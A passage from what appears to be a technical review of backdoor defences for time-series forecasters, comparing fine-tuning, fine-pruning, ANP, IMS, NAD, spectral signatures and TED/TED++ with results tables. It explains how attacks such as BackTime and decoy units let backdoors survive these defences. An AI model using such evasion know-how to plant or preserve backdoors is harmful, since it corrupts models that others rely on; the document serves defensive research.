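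A more recent method, *NT-ML* (Huo and Wolter, 2025), is even harder to transfer to forecasting. It relies on the fact that when a poisoned classifier sees a trigger, its second choice is usually the true class. The method trains one model on the poisoned data, then trains a second on the first one's outputs with the labelled class removed. The two models then learn from each other on a clean set equal to 1% of the training data. In Huo and Wolter's tests on six attacks, NT-ML had the lowest attack success rate on all three image datasets, while each of the five rival defences failed against at least one attack. A forecaster outputs a single number for each channel and step, so it has no second choice to recover.

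Neither of the two main forecasting studies tested FT-SAM, FST or NT-ML.

### Results on forecasters

Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned each poisoned forecaster on 5% of the training windows, all clean, at a learning rate of 0.0001. These are the results on PEMS03, averaged over the three forecasters:

| Attack | Target error before | Target error after | Clean error before | Clean error after | FDER |
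|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 17.8 | 30.9 | 17.6 | 19.0 | 0.625 |
| Manhattan | 20.3 | 31.0 | 17.7 | 19.7 | 0.608 |
| FreqBack-TSF | 14.7 | 22.5 | 17.6 | 18.8 | 0.641 |
| BackTime | 14.2 | 18.2 | 17.6 | 18.9 | 0.594 |

Under BackTime, fine-tuning closed less than a fifth of the gap between the undefended target error and the rough baseline of 35.6, so triggered forecasts were still much closer to the attacker's target than a clean model's would be. Fine-tuning also made ordinary forecasts 7.5% worse. BackTime's target error after fine-tuning was between 18 and 20 whether the target shape was a cone, an upward trend or an up-and-down curve.

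Further training on clean data makes clean forecasts worse, probably because the model overfits to a few hundred windows. The averages also hide large differences between the forecasters. Under BackTime, for example, target error after fine-tuning was 13.3 on SimpleTM and 23.5 on TimesNet.

Fine-tuning did better on Weather. Target error under BackTime rose from 15.9 to 51.1, while clean error rose from 10.8 to 11.6, giving an FDER of 0.743. Under FreqBack-TSF, target error rose even more, from 13.4 to 53.9, but clean error rose by 29%. On ETTm1, target error under BackTime rose from 0.81 to 1.29 and clean error from 1.11 to 1.25.

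These results don't settle whether triggers that resemble ordinary noise are easier to unlearn, as the toy suggests. BackTime fits its triggers to the surrounding data, so they should be easier to unlearn than Random's fixed trigger. But on PEMS03, fine-tuning raised target error by 28% under BackTime and 74% under Random. On Weather, BackTime had the larger increase, with its target error more than tripling. These increases aren't directly comparable, because the highest attainable target error differs between attacks.

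Obioma and colleagues also compare against a weaker form of fine-tuning that trains only the forecaster's final linear layer. In Min and colleagues' experiments on classifiers, the equivalent method did nothing at low poisoning rates. Obioma and colleagues run it once with some clean data and once on the received series alone. The second version is unlikely to remove a backdoor, because the received series still contains the forged futures that taught the forecaster the backdoor.

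### What a clean subset costs

Nguyen and colleagues call building a trusted clean time-series dataset "prohibitively expensive", but the expense depends heavily on how the defender chooses the windows.

A random 5% of the PEMS03 training windows would best cover different hours and days, but someone would have to verify about 71% of the table's rows as clean. Each row belongs to 24 windows, and the chance that none of them is drawn is only 0.95^24, or 29%. A defender who could verify that much data would hardly need to repair the old model and could train a new one on the verified rows.

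Consecutive windows require far less data. The same 785 windows, taken in one block, cover only 808 rows, which is 2.8 days of traffic and about 289,000 sensor readings. But a block from Tuesday to Thursday contains no weekend. Three separate full days would supply 795 windows and could include a weekday, a Saturday and a Sunday. Less frequent measurements require a longer block. On ETTm1, which has a reading every 15 minutes, 5% of the windows form a 22-day block from a training period of about 14 months. That block may contain enough data, but it would miss most of the seasons.

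Mistakes in checking the data can also preserve part of the backdoor. Suppose the defender overlooks one forged event among the 785 windows. In the toy model, one window now has r = 1 and a forged future, which pulls b back towards its original value with a strength of 1/785, or 0.0013. The leak pulls b towards zero with a strength of 0.001. The two balance when b is at about 56% of its original value, and further training will not lower it. The real effect could be larger, since six more windows contain the full trigger and part of the target.

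Another option is to secure the sensors and record new data. Recording 785 windows at five-minute intervals takes less than three days. This avoids authenticating old records, so for fast measurements, obtaining clean data may take much less effort than Nguyen and colleagues suggest. But an attacker who plans to use the backdoor must be able to alter live readings, and so could also forge the new data.

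If the attacker inserts only the trigger, though, the recording helps the defender, because it pairs the trigger with what the traffic did next. In the toy model, one such window among 785 makes b decay more than twice as fast. After 1,000 steps, about 63% of the backdoor would be left instead of 82%.

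## Does pruning inactive units remove the backdoor?

Pruning deletes units from a trained network. A unit is one of the values a hidden layer computes or, in a convolutional network, the output of one filter. Fine-tuning can't change a weight whose gradient is zero on every clean window, but a defender can still delete the unit the weight belongs to. Fine-pruning removes the units that clean data activates least, then fine-tunes the rest. On forecasters, however, the pruning step seems to add little to what fine-tuning achieves alone.

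### Units that only the trigger uses

Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, reasoned that a network with a backdoor must have spare capacity, since it learns to recognise the trigger without getting worse at its ordinary task. The units that recognise the trigger might therefore be inactive on clean inputs. In a face-recognition network, they found units that were inactive on clean images and active on images with the trigger.

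The tested networks use the ReLU activation function, which outputs zero for any negative input and leaves positive inputs unchanged. A "quiet", or dormant, unit therefore outputs exactly zero. Deleting it does not reduce accuracy on the inputs that leave it dormant, and those inputs produce no gradient for its weights.

Fine-pruning has four steps:

1. Run the network on clean validation examples and record each unit's mean activation.
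2. Delete the unit with the lowest mean.
3. Measure accuracy on the clean examples, and return to step 2 unless it has fallen below a chosen threshold.
4. Fine-tune the remaining network on clean data.

Liu and colleagues pruned only the last convolutional layer, where removing a unit affects the network's behaviour more than in earlier layers. They observed roughly three phases. The first units pruned responded to neither clean inputs nor the trigger, so removing them had no effect. The next units responded only to the trigger, and the attack began to fail as they were removed. Pruning then removed units needed for clean inputs, and accuracy dropped. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can observe only this drop in accuracy.

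### Why pruning alone was not enough

In the original tests, Liu and colleagues used a face recogniser triggered by a pair of sunglasses, a spoken-digit recogniser triggered by a noise pattern, and a traffic-sign detector triggered by a sticky note. Pruning alone, stopped once clean accuracy had fallen by more than 4%, cut the attack's success rate from 99% to 0% on faces, from 77% to 13% on speech and from 98% to 35% on traffic signs. The backdoors weakened only after 68% to 82% of the layer's units had been removed.

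They judged this insufficient because an attacker who expects pruning can prepare for it. Such an attacker trains a clean network, removes its dormant units, and then trains the smaller network on poisoned data, so that the backdoor and the ordinary task have to share units. The attacker then puts the removed units back as decoys, with their biases lowered to keep them dormant. The defender's pruning deletes the decoys first. On speech, reducing the success rate to 13% against this attack also reduced clean accuracy by 55%.

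Fine-tuning after pruning fixed most of this. The table shows attack success rates in per cent. The last column is for the attack with decoys, and the others are for the ordinary attack.

| Task | No defence | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning | Fine-pruning against decoys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Speech | 77.0 | 43.5 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Traffic signs | 99.1 | 92.1 | 28.8 | 36.6 |

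Clean accuracy never fell by more than 0.2 percentage points. The two steps complement each other because pruning removes a backdoor in dormant units, while fine-tuning can affect one that shares units with the ordinary task.

The BackTime attacker changes only the data, so can't install decoys, but may not need them. A unit that detects a four-step wobble will also respond faintly to real wobbles, which are common in traffic counts. In the two-weight forecaster, this response lets fine-tuning weaken the backdoor. It also makes the unit look more active, so pruning may work least well on the triggers that fine-tuning removes most easily.

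### What is an inactive unit in a forecaster?

Nguyen and colleagues used the same procedure with a different stopping rule. They ranked units by mean activation on clean validation windows and removed 1% or 5% of them per round until the mean absolute error on those windows had risen by more than 1%, 10% or 20%. Then they fine-tuned as before. For a forecaster that starts at an error of 17.6, pruning would stop once the error passed about 17.8, 19.4 or 21.1.

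Ranking units by mean activation is harder to apply to forecasting models than the stopping rule. Liu and colleagues cautioned that they had tested only convolutional networks with ReLU, and forecasting models contain several kinds of layer in which a low mean activation is a poor guide to whether a unit matters.

Smooth activation functions make it harder to tell dormant units from active ones. GELU, which is common in Transformers, outputs values down to about −0.17 and is almost never exactly zero. Many layers have no activation function, and their positive and negative outputs can cancel when averaged. A unit that alternates between 1 and −1 has a mean of zero, so ranking by mean would delete it before a unit that always outputs 0.02 and carries no information. Ranking by mean absolute value fixes that case but would keep a unit that always outputs 3, which is just as uninformative. Ranking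 by variance over clean windows would work better.

Normalisation layers cause a different problem. Batch normalisation sets each unit's mean and spread with two learned parameters, so a unit's mean activation just after the layer is one of those parameters. Layer normalisation, the usual choice in Transformers, rescales all the units at one position together, so deleting one changes the values of the rest.

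It isn't obvious what to prune in an attention layer. The candidates include attention heads, dimensions of the embedding (the list of numbers that represents each input element), and parts of the matrices that compare one element with another. *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2025) pruned embedding dimensions in a vision Transformer, using a learned mask instead of mean activations. Two of the three backdoors fell to a median success rate below 7%, but the third, IAB, stayed at 67% or higher. IAB's trigger changes from image to image, much as BackTime's changes from one poisoned time to the next.

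FEDformer and SimpleTM also work on transformed versions of the series. FEDformer uses Fourier coefficients, each of which measures how much of one frequency the history contains. In a 12-step history, the wobble from the traffic example, taken alone, has energy at five of the seven available frequencies, with 80% of it in the two highest. Ordinary noise has energy at the same frequencies, so no coefficient reflects only the trigger. SimpleTM uses wavelets, whose coefficients for fast movements fluctuate around zero. These coefficients would look inactive if judged by their mean, even though a short trigger shows up mainly in them.

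A unit can also be inactive because the clean data lack the conditions it responds to. Huo and Wolter warn that removing dormant units may reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs. In a traffic forecaster, a unit that responds to accidents or storms might never activate during three normal days. Deleting it would leave validation error unchanged, but forecasts would be less accurate during the next accident or storm.

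### What pruning adds to fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is half of fine-pruning, so the value of pruning lies in the difference between the two. These are the PEMS03 averages from Nguyen and colleagues:

| Attack | Target error, fine-tuning | Target error, fine-pruning | Clean error, fine-tuning | Clean error, fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 30.9 | 31.6 | 19.0 | 19.0 |
| Manhattan | 31.0 | 34.4 | 19.7 | 19.6 |
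| FreqBack-TSF | 22.5 | 23.5 | 18.8 | 19.1 |
| BackTime | 18.2 | 19.7 | 18.9 | 18.7 |

Fine-pruning has a higher target error than fine-tuning in every row, but FEDformer accounts for most of the gap under BackTime. Target error rose from 17.8 to 21.4 on FEDformer, from 13.3 to 14.0 on SimpleTM and from 23.5 to 23.8 on TimesNet. On Weather, however, FEDformer's target error under BackTime was lower with fine-pruning (58.0) than with fine-tuning (69.5), which was enough to make fine-pruning's Weather average lower too, at 48.3 against 51.1.

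Averaged across forecasters, fine-pruning has the better FDER, which also counts clean error, for all twelve combinations of dataset and attack. The mean advantage is about 0.015. With the forecasters separated, fine-pruning does better in 25 of 36 comparisons, including all twelve on SimpleTM.

Fine-pruning's small recorded advantage could be due entirely to the choice of settings, because it had six to choose from and fine-tuning had one. If pruning did nothing, the seven results differed only by chance, and Nguyen and colleagues kept the best of the six each time, fine-pruning would be expected to win six out of seven comparisons, or about 31 of the 36.

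The comparison shows that adding this form of pruning to fine-tuning gives little extra protection, but forecasters may still have units that serve only the trigger. The ranking may have missed them, since Nguyen and colleagues don't specify which layers they pruned or whether they averaged signed or absolute activations. The stopping rule may also have ended the pruning too early. In image models, the backdoor survived until most of a layer had been pruned, whereas the SafeTime results with a 5% limit suggest that some forecasters may exceed a 1% tolerance after losing only a few units.

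Results before fine-tuning would help settle this. A researcher who knows the trigger could compare each unit's activity on clean and triggered windows, then delete units, starting with those least active on clean windows, and track both errors. As a control, the researcher could delete the same number of units at random. If target error rose equally in both cases, the cause would be lost capacity rather than the removal of units specific to the backdoor.

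### Pruning by sensitivity

A unit can be important to the backdoor without being inactive, so later methods used other signs to find such units. In *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, Wu and Wang (2021) multiplied the weights and biases of each unit in an image classifier by factors close to 1, chosen to increase the error on clean images as much as possible. Networks with a backdoor lost accuracy more easily than clean ones, and they assigned most of the misclassified images to the attacker's class, although no image contained a trigger. Wu and Wang attribute this to dormant units, which a slight increase in weights or bias can activate, pushing the output towards the attacker's class.

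Their method, adversarial neuron pruning (ANP), gives each unit a mask value m between 0 and 1 and minimises

α × clean loss with the mask + (1 − α) × worst clean loss when the masked weights and the biases also change slightly

The coefficient α balances accuracy against robustness. The method starts with every mask value m at 1, then alternates between finding a damaging change and adjusting the masks to limit the damage. At the end, it deletes the units whose mask values fall below a threshold. Batch normalisation cancels any change that scales a unit's weights and bias together, so Wu and Wang changed its scale and shift parameters instead.

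Learning masks takes much less data than retraining weights. The classifier they used has 4,810 units and about 11 million weights. With 500 clean images, the average over six attacks was:

| Defence | Attack success (%) | Loss of clean accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 97.6 | – |
| Fine-tuning, learning rate 0.01 | 12.4 | 3.5 |
| Fine-tuning, learning rate 0.02 | 3.0 | 7.0 |
| Fine-pruning | 21.3 | 2.0 |
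| ANP | 1.2 | 1.5 |

ANP did worse in later tests. Dunnett and colleagues compared defences on 288 combinations of attack, network, image dataset and poisoning rate. With ten clean images per class, the median attack success rate was 25.2% after ANP and 6.0% after fine-pruning, the reverse of their order in the table.

ANP isn't among the thirteen defences that Nguyen and colleagues adapted. Its objective doesn't require classes, so a forecasting version could use forecast error as the loss. However, sensitivity would be a less specific sign of a backdoor, because every unit in the last hidden layer affects a forecast. The most sensitive units may be those that contribute most to ordinary forecasts.

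### Invertible pruning masks

The newest pruning method in the forecasting comparison is IMS (Invertible Masking using Selection), which Dunnett and colleagues developed for image classifiers. It learns two pruned versions of the same network. The main version, which the defender deploys, should keep the ordinary behaviour and lose the backdoor, while the inverse version should do the opposite.

Each unit has two learned values between 0 and 1, called a and s, which determine its place in the two versions:

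main mask = σ(k(a − 0.5)) + s × σ(k(0.5 − a))

inverse mask = σ(k(0.5 − a)) + s × σ(k(a − 0.5))

The sigmoid function σ maps any number to between 0 and 1, and k = 20 makes the switch nearly all-or-nothing. The two versions share a unit when s is 1, because both masks are then 1, and only one version keeps it when s is 0. For example, with a = 0.1 and s = 0, the main mask is 0.0003 and the inverse mask is 0.9997, so the main version loses the unit. Without shared units, the method would have to split the whole network in two, and neither half would work well.

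The defender doesn't have the trigger, so IMS has to construct a substitute while it learns the masks. After an initial stage, it alternates between two levels of optimisation:

1. Initial stage: adjust a and s on clean data until the main version agrees with the original network and the inverse version disagrees with it. This takes units that only the ordinary task needs out of the inverse version.
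2. Inner level: for each clean input, find a limited change that alters the original network's output and has the same effect on the inverse version. The inverse version lacks units for the ordinary task, so a change that works on both probably acts through the backdoor.
3. Outer level: adjust a and s so that the main version gives its normal output despite this change, while the inverse version still responds to it.

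On the 288 image combinations, again with ten clean images per class, IMS left a median attack success rate of 4.7%. It was also better than fine-pruning at restoring the right answer. Dunnett and colleagues measured how far accuracy on triggered images fell short of the original clean accuracy, and the median shortfall was 28.5% for IMS and 56.1% for fine-pruning. Fine-pruning therefore often stopped the attacker's answer without restoring the correct one. In a forecaster, target error can't show whether a defence has restored the correct forecast or only stopped the attacker's. However, IMS lost more clean accuracy, a median of 9.8% against 6.2% for fine-pruning.

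For classifiers, IMS measures agreement by multiplying the two sets of class probabilities. Nguyen and colleagues instead defined agreement between two forecasts as exp(−αd), where d is the mean squared difference between them. Agreement is 1 for identical forecasts and approaches 0 as d grows. The loss is −log(agreement) when two forecasts should match and −log(1 − agreement) when they should differ, with a small constant inside each logarithm to keep it finite.

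The adapted method had almost no effect on the backdoors. Averaged over the three forecasters, its FDER ranged from 0.466 to 0.545 across the twelve combinations of dataset and attack, where 0.5 is the score for doing nothing. These are the results on PEMS03 under the Random attack:

| Forecaster | Clean error before | Clean error after | Target error before | Target error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
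| FEDformer | 16.286 | 16.286 | 14.959 | 14.953 |
| SimpleTM | 17.510 | 17.513 | 19.007 | 19.014 |
| TimesNet | 19.104 | 23.919 | 19.351 | 19.225 |

Pruning left FEDformer and SimpleTM practically unchanged. TimesNet lost a quarter of its accuracy and kept its backdoor. On Weather, pruning barely changed any of the three forecasters under any of the four attacks. The clearest improvement was for FEDformer under BackTime, where target error on PEMS03 rose from 10.8 to 13.6 and FDER reached 0.586.

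### Did smeared triggers cause the failure?

Nguyen and colleagues suggest that IMS fails because the attacker poisons only some of the channels. The inner level searches for a change to all channels at once, which dilutes the signal from the attacked ones and leaves the reconstructed trigger "smeared" across the whole input. The masks then learn to resist a pattern that doesn't resemble the real trigger.

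A rough calculation supports part of this. Suppose a reconstructed trigger activates the backdoor completely, and that the forecast would otherwise stay at the baseline. The hump from the traffic example then appears in 30% of the channels for seven of the twelve steps, which gives d = 0.011 in squared standard deviations. Suppose instead that the search raises every recent reading by 0.2 standard deviations, and the forecaster carries this rise forward. That gives d = 0.04, almost four times as much, so the search can change the forecast more by moving the current level of the series than by finding the trigger.

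But dilution across channels can't be the whole problem in this example, because even if the attacker had poisoned every channel, the backdoor would give d = 0.037, still slightly less than the ordinary rise. The more basic problem is that a forecaster should respond to higher readings, whereas an image classifier should give the same label after a small change to a photograph. When the search finds an ordinary rise, the outer level trains the main version to ignore information it needs.

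Neither mechanism explains why FEDformer and SimpleTM barely changed. Masks trained against the wrong trigger should still delete some units and change the forecasts. The errors match almost to the third decimal, which suggests that IMS deleted hardly anything. One possible cause is the penalty that controls how many units IMS selects for pruning. In a test on traffic-sign images, Dunnett and colleagues found that raising the penalty's weight from 10 to 20 increased the IAB attack's success rate after the defence from 1.1% to 87.9%. A weight that suits class probabilities may be far too strong for squared forecast differences, and Nguyen and colleagues report tuning only one IMS setting, the limit on input changes.

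They didn't test the smearing explanation directly. They ran BackTime with all 358 sensors poisoned, which removes the dilution, but tried only PDB and their own defence against it. Running IMS in that setting would help test the explanation, as long as the experiment also recorded how many units the masks removed. If the masks still removed almost none, the smeared trigger would not be the main problem.

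## Can hidden activations be used to find or erase the backdoor?

Neural attention distillation (NAD) retrains a poisoned model so that its hidden activations, the numbers it computes between its input and its output, match those of a partly repaired copy. Spectral signatures, TED and TED++ flag training examples with unusual activations so that the defender can discard them and retrain. On forecasters, NAD suppresses the backdoor no better than plain fine-tuning, and the other three methods usually have almost no effect.

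### How NAD works

Li, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Attention Distillation*, start with a poisoned image classifier and a small clean subset. The method has two steps:

1. Copy the poisoned model and fine-tune the copy on the clean subset. This copy is the teacher, and its weights then stay fixed.
2. Return to the original poisoned model, the student, and train it on the same clean subset. Add a penalty to the usual loss for differences between the student's activations and the teacher's.

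NAD does not compare activations one by one. A convolutional layer outputs a stack of feature maps, each of which is a grid showing where in the image one filter responded. NAD collapses the stack into a single grid, the attention map:

A = |F₁|^p + |F₂|^p + … + |F_C|^p

Here F₁ to F_C are the layer's feature maps, and the sum applies separately at each position. A larger p gives more weight to the strongest activations, and Li and colleagues used p = 2 in their main tests. NAD then divides the map by its length, ‖A‖, which is the square root of the sum of its squared values. This removes differences in overall strength and leaves only the pattern. The student minimises, on average over the clean examples,

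ordinary loss + β × sum over layers of ‖ A_teacher/‖A_teacher‖ − A_student/‖A_student‖ ‖

The weight β sets how closely the student must follow the teacher.

Suppose a layer has two feature maps and four positions. One map is 1 everywhere. The other detects the trigger, and in the student it is 3 at the last position and 0 elsewhere. With p = 2, the student's attention map is (1, 1, 1, 10), or (0.10, 0.10, 0.10, 0.99) after normalisation. If fine-tuning has reduced the teacher's response to the trigger from 3 to 1, the teacher's map is (1, 1, 1, 2), or (0.38, 0.38, 0.38, 0.76) after normalisation. The distance between the normalised maps is 0.54, and reducing it would weaken the student's detector.

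That comparison requires an input that activates the detector, and the defender has only clean inputs. For p = 2, the attention term's gradient for each activation is proportional to the activation itself, so a unit at exactly zero receives none. The formula therefore doesn't support Li and colleagues' argument that the term still helps by mixing backdoor units with ordinary ones in a sum, which they say gives the backdoor units a gradient even when clean data do not activate them. Like fine-tuning, NAD relies on clean examples that activate the detector at least slightly.

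The attention term also cannot change the backdoor weight b in the two-weight forecaster from the discussion of fine-tuning, because b acts after the last hidden layer. The term can only pull the student's detector towards the teacher's, which helps only if fine-tuning has already weakened the teacher's detector.

### NAD on image classifiers

NAD worked far better than fine-tuning in the original tests. Li and colleagues gave every defence 5% of the clean training data and ran six attacks, five on CIFAR-10 and one on GTSRB, a set of traffic-sign photographs. NAD reduced the average attack success rate from 99.0% to 7.2%, and clean accuracy fell from 83.5% to 80.8%.

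These results are probably somewhat optimistic, because Li and colleagues set β separately for each attack, and a defender doesn't know which attack to expect. They also suggest that a defender could raise β until clean accuracy drops below an acceptable level. At β = 50,000, the model lost more than half its accuracy.

Later tests found a smaller advantage for NAD. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2022) reported in *Eliminating Backdoor Triggers for Deep Neural Networks Using Attention Relation Graph Distillation* that NAD left a non-negligible attack success rate and lowered accuracy. In *From Toxic to Trustworthy*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) tested it on PreActResNet-18, which they chose because earlier evaluations had found it especially hard to repair. Huo and Wolter compared their own defence with NAD and others. The table shows average attack success rates in per cent, all with 5%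 clean data.

| Test | No defence | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning | NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB | 99.0 | 37.4 | 67.0 | 7.2 |
| Zhang and colleagues, PreActResNet-18 | Nearly 100 | 60.6 | 26.1 | 49.5 |
| Huo and Wolter, CIFAR-10 | 94.4 | 13.2 | 20.7 | 12.0 |
| Huo and Wolter, GTSRB | 77.8 | 35.1 | 11.2 | 25.1 |
| Huo and Wolter, CIFAR-100 | 83.9 | 9.1 | 5.1 | 3.3 |

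NAD beat fine-tuning in every row, but in the later tests it tended to fail where fine-tuning failed. In Huo and Wolter's experiments, the LC attack on CIFAR-10 still succeeded 54% of the time after fine-tuning and 45% after NAD. For the BPP attack on GTSRB, the figures were 67% and 64%. This is to be expected, because NAD's student network learns from a fine-tuned teacher and can inherit whatever the teacher has kept of the backdoor.

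When Li and colleagues trained for 20 passes over the clean data instead of the usual ten, the student began to overfit to the "partially purified" teacher. They therefore recommend stopping when validation accuracy no longer improves, after about five passes. They also trained teachers from scratch on the clean subset, which contained no triggers. These teachers removed the backdoor well but were poor classifiers. In a test on one attack, their accuracy was only 61% to 65%, and the student's fell from 85.7% to between 74.5% and 79.1%, depending on the teacher's architecture.

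### NAD on forecasters

For the forecasting version, Nguyen and colleagues trained the teacher and the student for 50 passes each on the same 5% of clean windows as in plain fine-tuning, and tried 0.1, 1, 100 and 1,000 times the default β. These are the PEMS03 averages, with fine-tuning for comparison:

| Attack | Target error, fine-tuning | Target error, NAD | Clean error, fine-tuning | Clean error, NAD |
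|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 30.91 | 26.81 | 19.00 | 18.80 |
| Manhattan | 31.00 | 26.18 | 19.66 | 19.26 |
| FreqBack-TSF | 22.48 | 20.30 | 18.84 | 18.54 |
| BackTime | 18.20 | 18.16 | 18.93 | 18.58 |

The pattern holds on the other datasets. NAD had a lower target error than fine-tuning in all twelve combinations of dataset and attack, and a lower clean error in ten. Its FDER was higher only for BackTime on PEMS03 (0.600 against 0.594), although NAD's results were chosen from four settings and fine-tuning had only one.

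Both differences could come from the attention term, which keeps the student's internal activity close to the teacher's. This makes it harder for the student to overfit to a few hundred clean windows, so ordinary forecasts lose less accuracy. The term also limits the changes that would weaken the backdoor, much of which the teacher still has. If the teacher resembles the fine-tuned model in the table, its target error under BackTime is about 18.2, which is roughly half that of a clean model and almost the same as the student's final error.

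NAD looks less like a useful compromise when the results are separated by model. Under BackTime, nearly all of its advantage over fine-tuning in clean error came from TimesNet, where fine-tuning raised the error from 19.5 to 23.0 and NAD raised it to 22.1. Under the Random attack, most of its shortfall in suppression came from FEDformer, where the target error reached 48.6 with fine-tuning but only 39.0 with NAD. FEDformer's clean error was 16.8 with fine-tuning and 16.6 with NAD, so the defender would give up a good deal of suppression for very little accuracy.

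Attention maps may also be less informative for forecasters than for image classifiers. Strong activity over an empty corner of a photograph is a sign that something is wrong. A forecasting trigger occupies the four most recent readings, which a clean forecaster should also rely on heavily, so an attention map over time steps could look much the same with and without a backdoor.

### Spectral signatures

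A filter acts on the training data instead of the weights. The defender trains a first model on all the data, uses its activations to pick out suspect examples, removes them, and trains a new model from scratch on the rest.

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, developed such a filter for classifiers. Suppose an attacker adds a trigger to some pictures of planes and labels them as birds. The bird class then contains thousands of real birds and a few planes. For each class in turn, the method works as follows:

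1. Take each image's vector of activations from a late layer and subtract the class average.
2. Find v, the direction in which these vectors spread out most (the top singular vector).
3. Score each image by the square of its centred vector's inner product with v.
4. Remove the images with the highest scores, up to 1.5 times the largest number of poisoned images expected.

The same calculation on raw pixels failed because ordinary pictures vary too much. Tran and colleagues suggest that a late layer works better because the trigger alone is enough to predict the label, so training amplifies the trigger's signal.

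Tran and colleagues also proved a condition under which the method works. Let ε be the poisoned fraction of the class, and let σ² be an upper limit on the variance of both the clean and poisoned groups in any direction. If the squared distance between the two groups' averages is at least 6σ²/ε, some threshold on the distance from the class average along v misclassifies less than a fraction ε of each group. With 5% poison, the condition requires the averages to be at least about 11σ apart. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and they did not try to find the smallest constant that would work.

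On CIFAR-10, 250 poisoned images in a class were enough to plant a backdoor that worked on about 90% of triggered test images. The filter often removed all of the poisoned images, and the retrained model's misclassification rate on triggered images was within 1% of a clean network's. Researchers have since applied the method elsewhere, including to models of program code in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025).

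The filter fails when clean and poisoned activations lie close together. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) applied it to classes of 800 images, of which 100 were poisoned. The threshold was loose enough to mark 135 images as suspect, yet the filter caught no poisoned images for most of the class pairs tested.

### TED and TED++

TED (topological evolution dynamics, 2024) tracks an example through the whole network instead of using only one layer. It needs some clean examples of each class. At each layer, it ranks these by their distance from the suspect example, starting with the nearest at zero, and records the rank of the first one that belongs to the predicted class.

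A clean picture of a truck might have ranks of 3, 1, 0 and 0 in four successive layers. If a trigger makes the model classify a picture of a dog as a truck, the picture resembles other dogs in early layers and moves towards the trucks in later ones, so its ranks might be 60, 45, 12 and 0. TED then applies principal component analysis to the rank sequences of clean examples to find their main patterns of variation. It flags any example whose sequence these patterns reproduce badly.

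Le, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *TED++* that a rank doesn't measure absolute distance. Activations far from all the clean data still have a nearest neighbour, and if that neighbour is a truck, the rank is zero. On CIFAR-10, with fewer than 100 clean images, TED's detection score fell below 0.7, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

TED++ therefore adds a distance limit. At each layer, it estimates how widely normal activations spread from the distances between neighbouring clean examples of the same class, and uses this estimate as the radius of a "tube" around them. An example outside the tube gets the worst possible rank, equal to the number of clean examples, while an example inside keeps its ordinary rank. The rest of the method is the same as TED. Le and colleagues report near-perfect detection with only five clean images per class.

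### Clusters instead of classes

All three methods compare an example with others of its class, but a forecaster has no classes, so Nguyen and colleagues used groups found by k-means clustering instead. This procedure chooses k centres, assigns each window to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its windows, and repeats the last two steps.

For spectral signatures, the activations of the penultimate layer were flattened into one vector per window, and each window was scored within its cluster. For TED and TED++, ranks were calculated within clusters, using 20 layers of SimpleTM but only five of FEDformer and TimesNet because of memory limits. TED and TED++ originally screened the inputs to a deployed classifier, but here they screen training windows.

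A k-means cluster is a poor replacement for a class. In the bird example, the planes stand out because the attacker's false label puts them among the birds. K-means uses no labels and groups windows with similar activations. If the backdoor changes the activations only slightly, a poisoned rush-hour window will join the clean rush-hour windows and look normal. If it changes them a lot, the poisoned windows may form their own cluster, where a search for a small minority would find nothing.

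The table shows the average FDER for each filter. A defence that changes nothing scores 0.5.

| Dataset | Filter | Random | Manhattan | FreqBack-TSF | BackTime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEMS03 | Spectral | 0.502 | 0.475 | 0.475 | 0.539 |
| PEMS03 | TED | 0.528 | 0.467 | 0.473 | 0.495 |
| PEMS03 | TED++ | 0.499 | 0.479 | 0.473 | 0.513 |
| Weather | Spectral | 0.628 | 0.528 | 0.492 | 0.488 |
| Weather | TED | 0.618 | 0.500 | 0.501 | 0.539 |
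| Weather | TED++ | 0.644 | 0.466 | 0.585 | 0.498 |
| ETTm1 | Spectral | 0.505 | 0.494 | 0.552 | 0.534 |
| ETTm1 | TED | 0.527 | 0.479 | 0.526 | 0.529 |
| ETTm1 | TED++ | 0.516 | 0.477 | 0.536 | 0.524 |

The main exceptions are on Weather under the Random attack. Spectral signatures helped all three forecasters there, raising average target error from 15.0 to 20.4 with no loss of clean accuracy. TED++ was less consistent. It raised FEDformer's target error from 13.4 to 45.2 while clean error rose only from 9.3 to 9.4, but it had almost no effect on SimpleTM, and its result on TimesNet was the near-false win described earlier.

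TED++ also did well on FEDformer against FreqBack-TSF on Weather, with an FDER of 0.753. Random and FreqBack-TSF both reuse a single trigger, which may make its effect on the activations easier to recognise. Under BackTime, which varies its triggers, TED++ raised FEDformer's target error only from 8.0 to 8.1. But a repeated trigger isn't enough on its own for TED++ to work well. On FEDformer with PEMS03, it scored just 0.561 and 0.500 against the two single-trigger attacks.

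Even a filter that ranked every window correctly would have to remove a lot of data. As in the traffic example, each poisoning event produces seven windows that contain the full trigger and at least part of the target. If events occur at 3% of time steps and don't overlap, these windows make up about 21% of the total. A defender who expected 3% poison and followed the rule of removing 1.5 times the expected amount would delete only 4.5% of all windows, leaving more than three-quarters of the poisoned ones in the training set.

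### Channel-level signal dilution

Nguyen and colleagues attribute the filters' failure to what they call channel-level signal dilution. The attacker alters 30% of the channels, but the filters give each window a single score, which depends mostly on the unaltered 70%.

Suppose that each channel has an anomaly score, with an average of 1 for clean channels and 2 for poisoned ones. If the window's score is the average over its channels, a poisoned window scores

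0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.3

The score of each attacked channel has doubled, but the window's score has risen by only 30%, from 1 to 1.3. Whether this is noticeable depends on how much the scores of clean windows vary. Suppose each channel's score has a standard deviation of 0.5. If the 358 channels in PEMS03 varied independently, their average would have a standard deviation of only 0.026, and a score of 1.3 would be easy to spot. But readings from traffic sensors tend to rise and fall together. If the correlation between every pair of channels is 0.5, the average has a standard deviation of 0.35, so the poisoned window is less than one standard deviation above normal. An attacked channel scored separately would be two standard deviations above normal.

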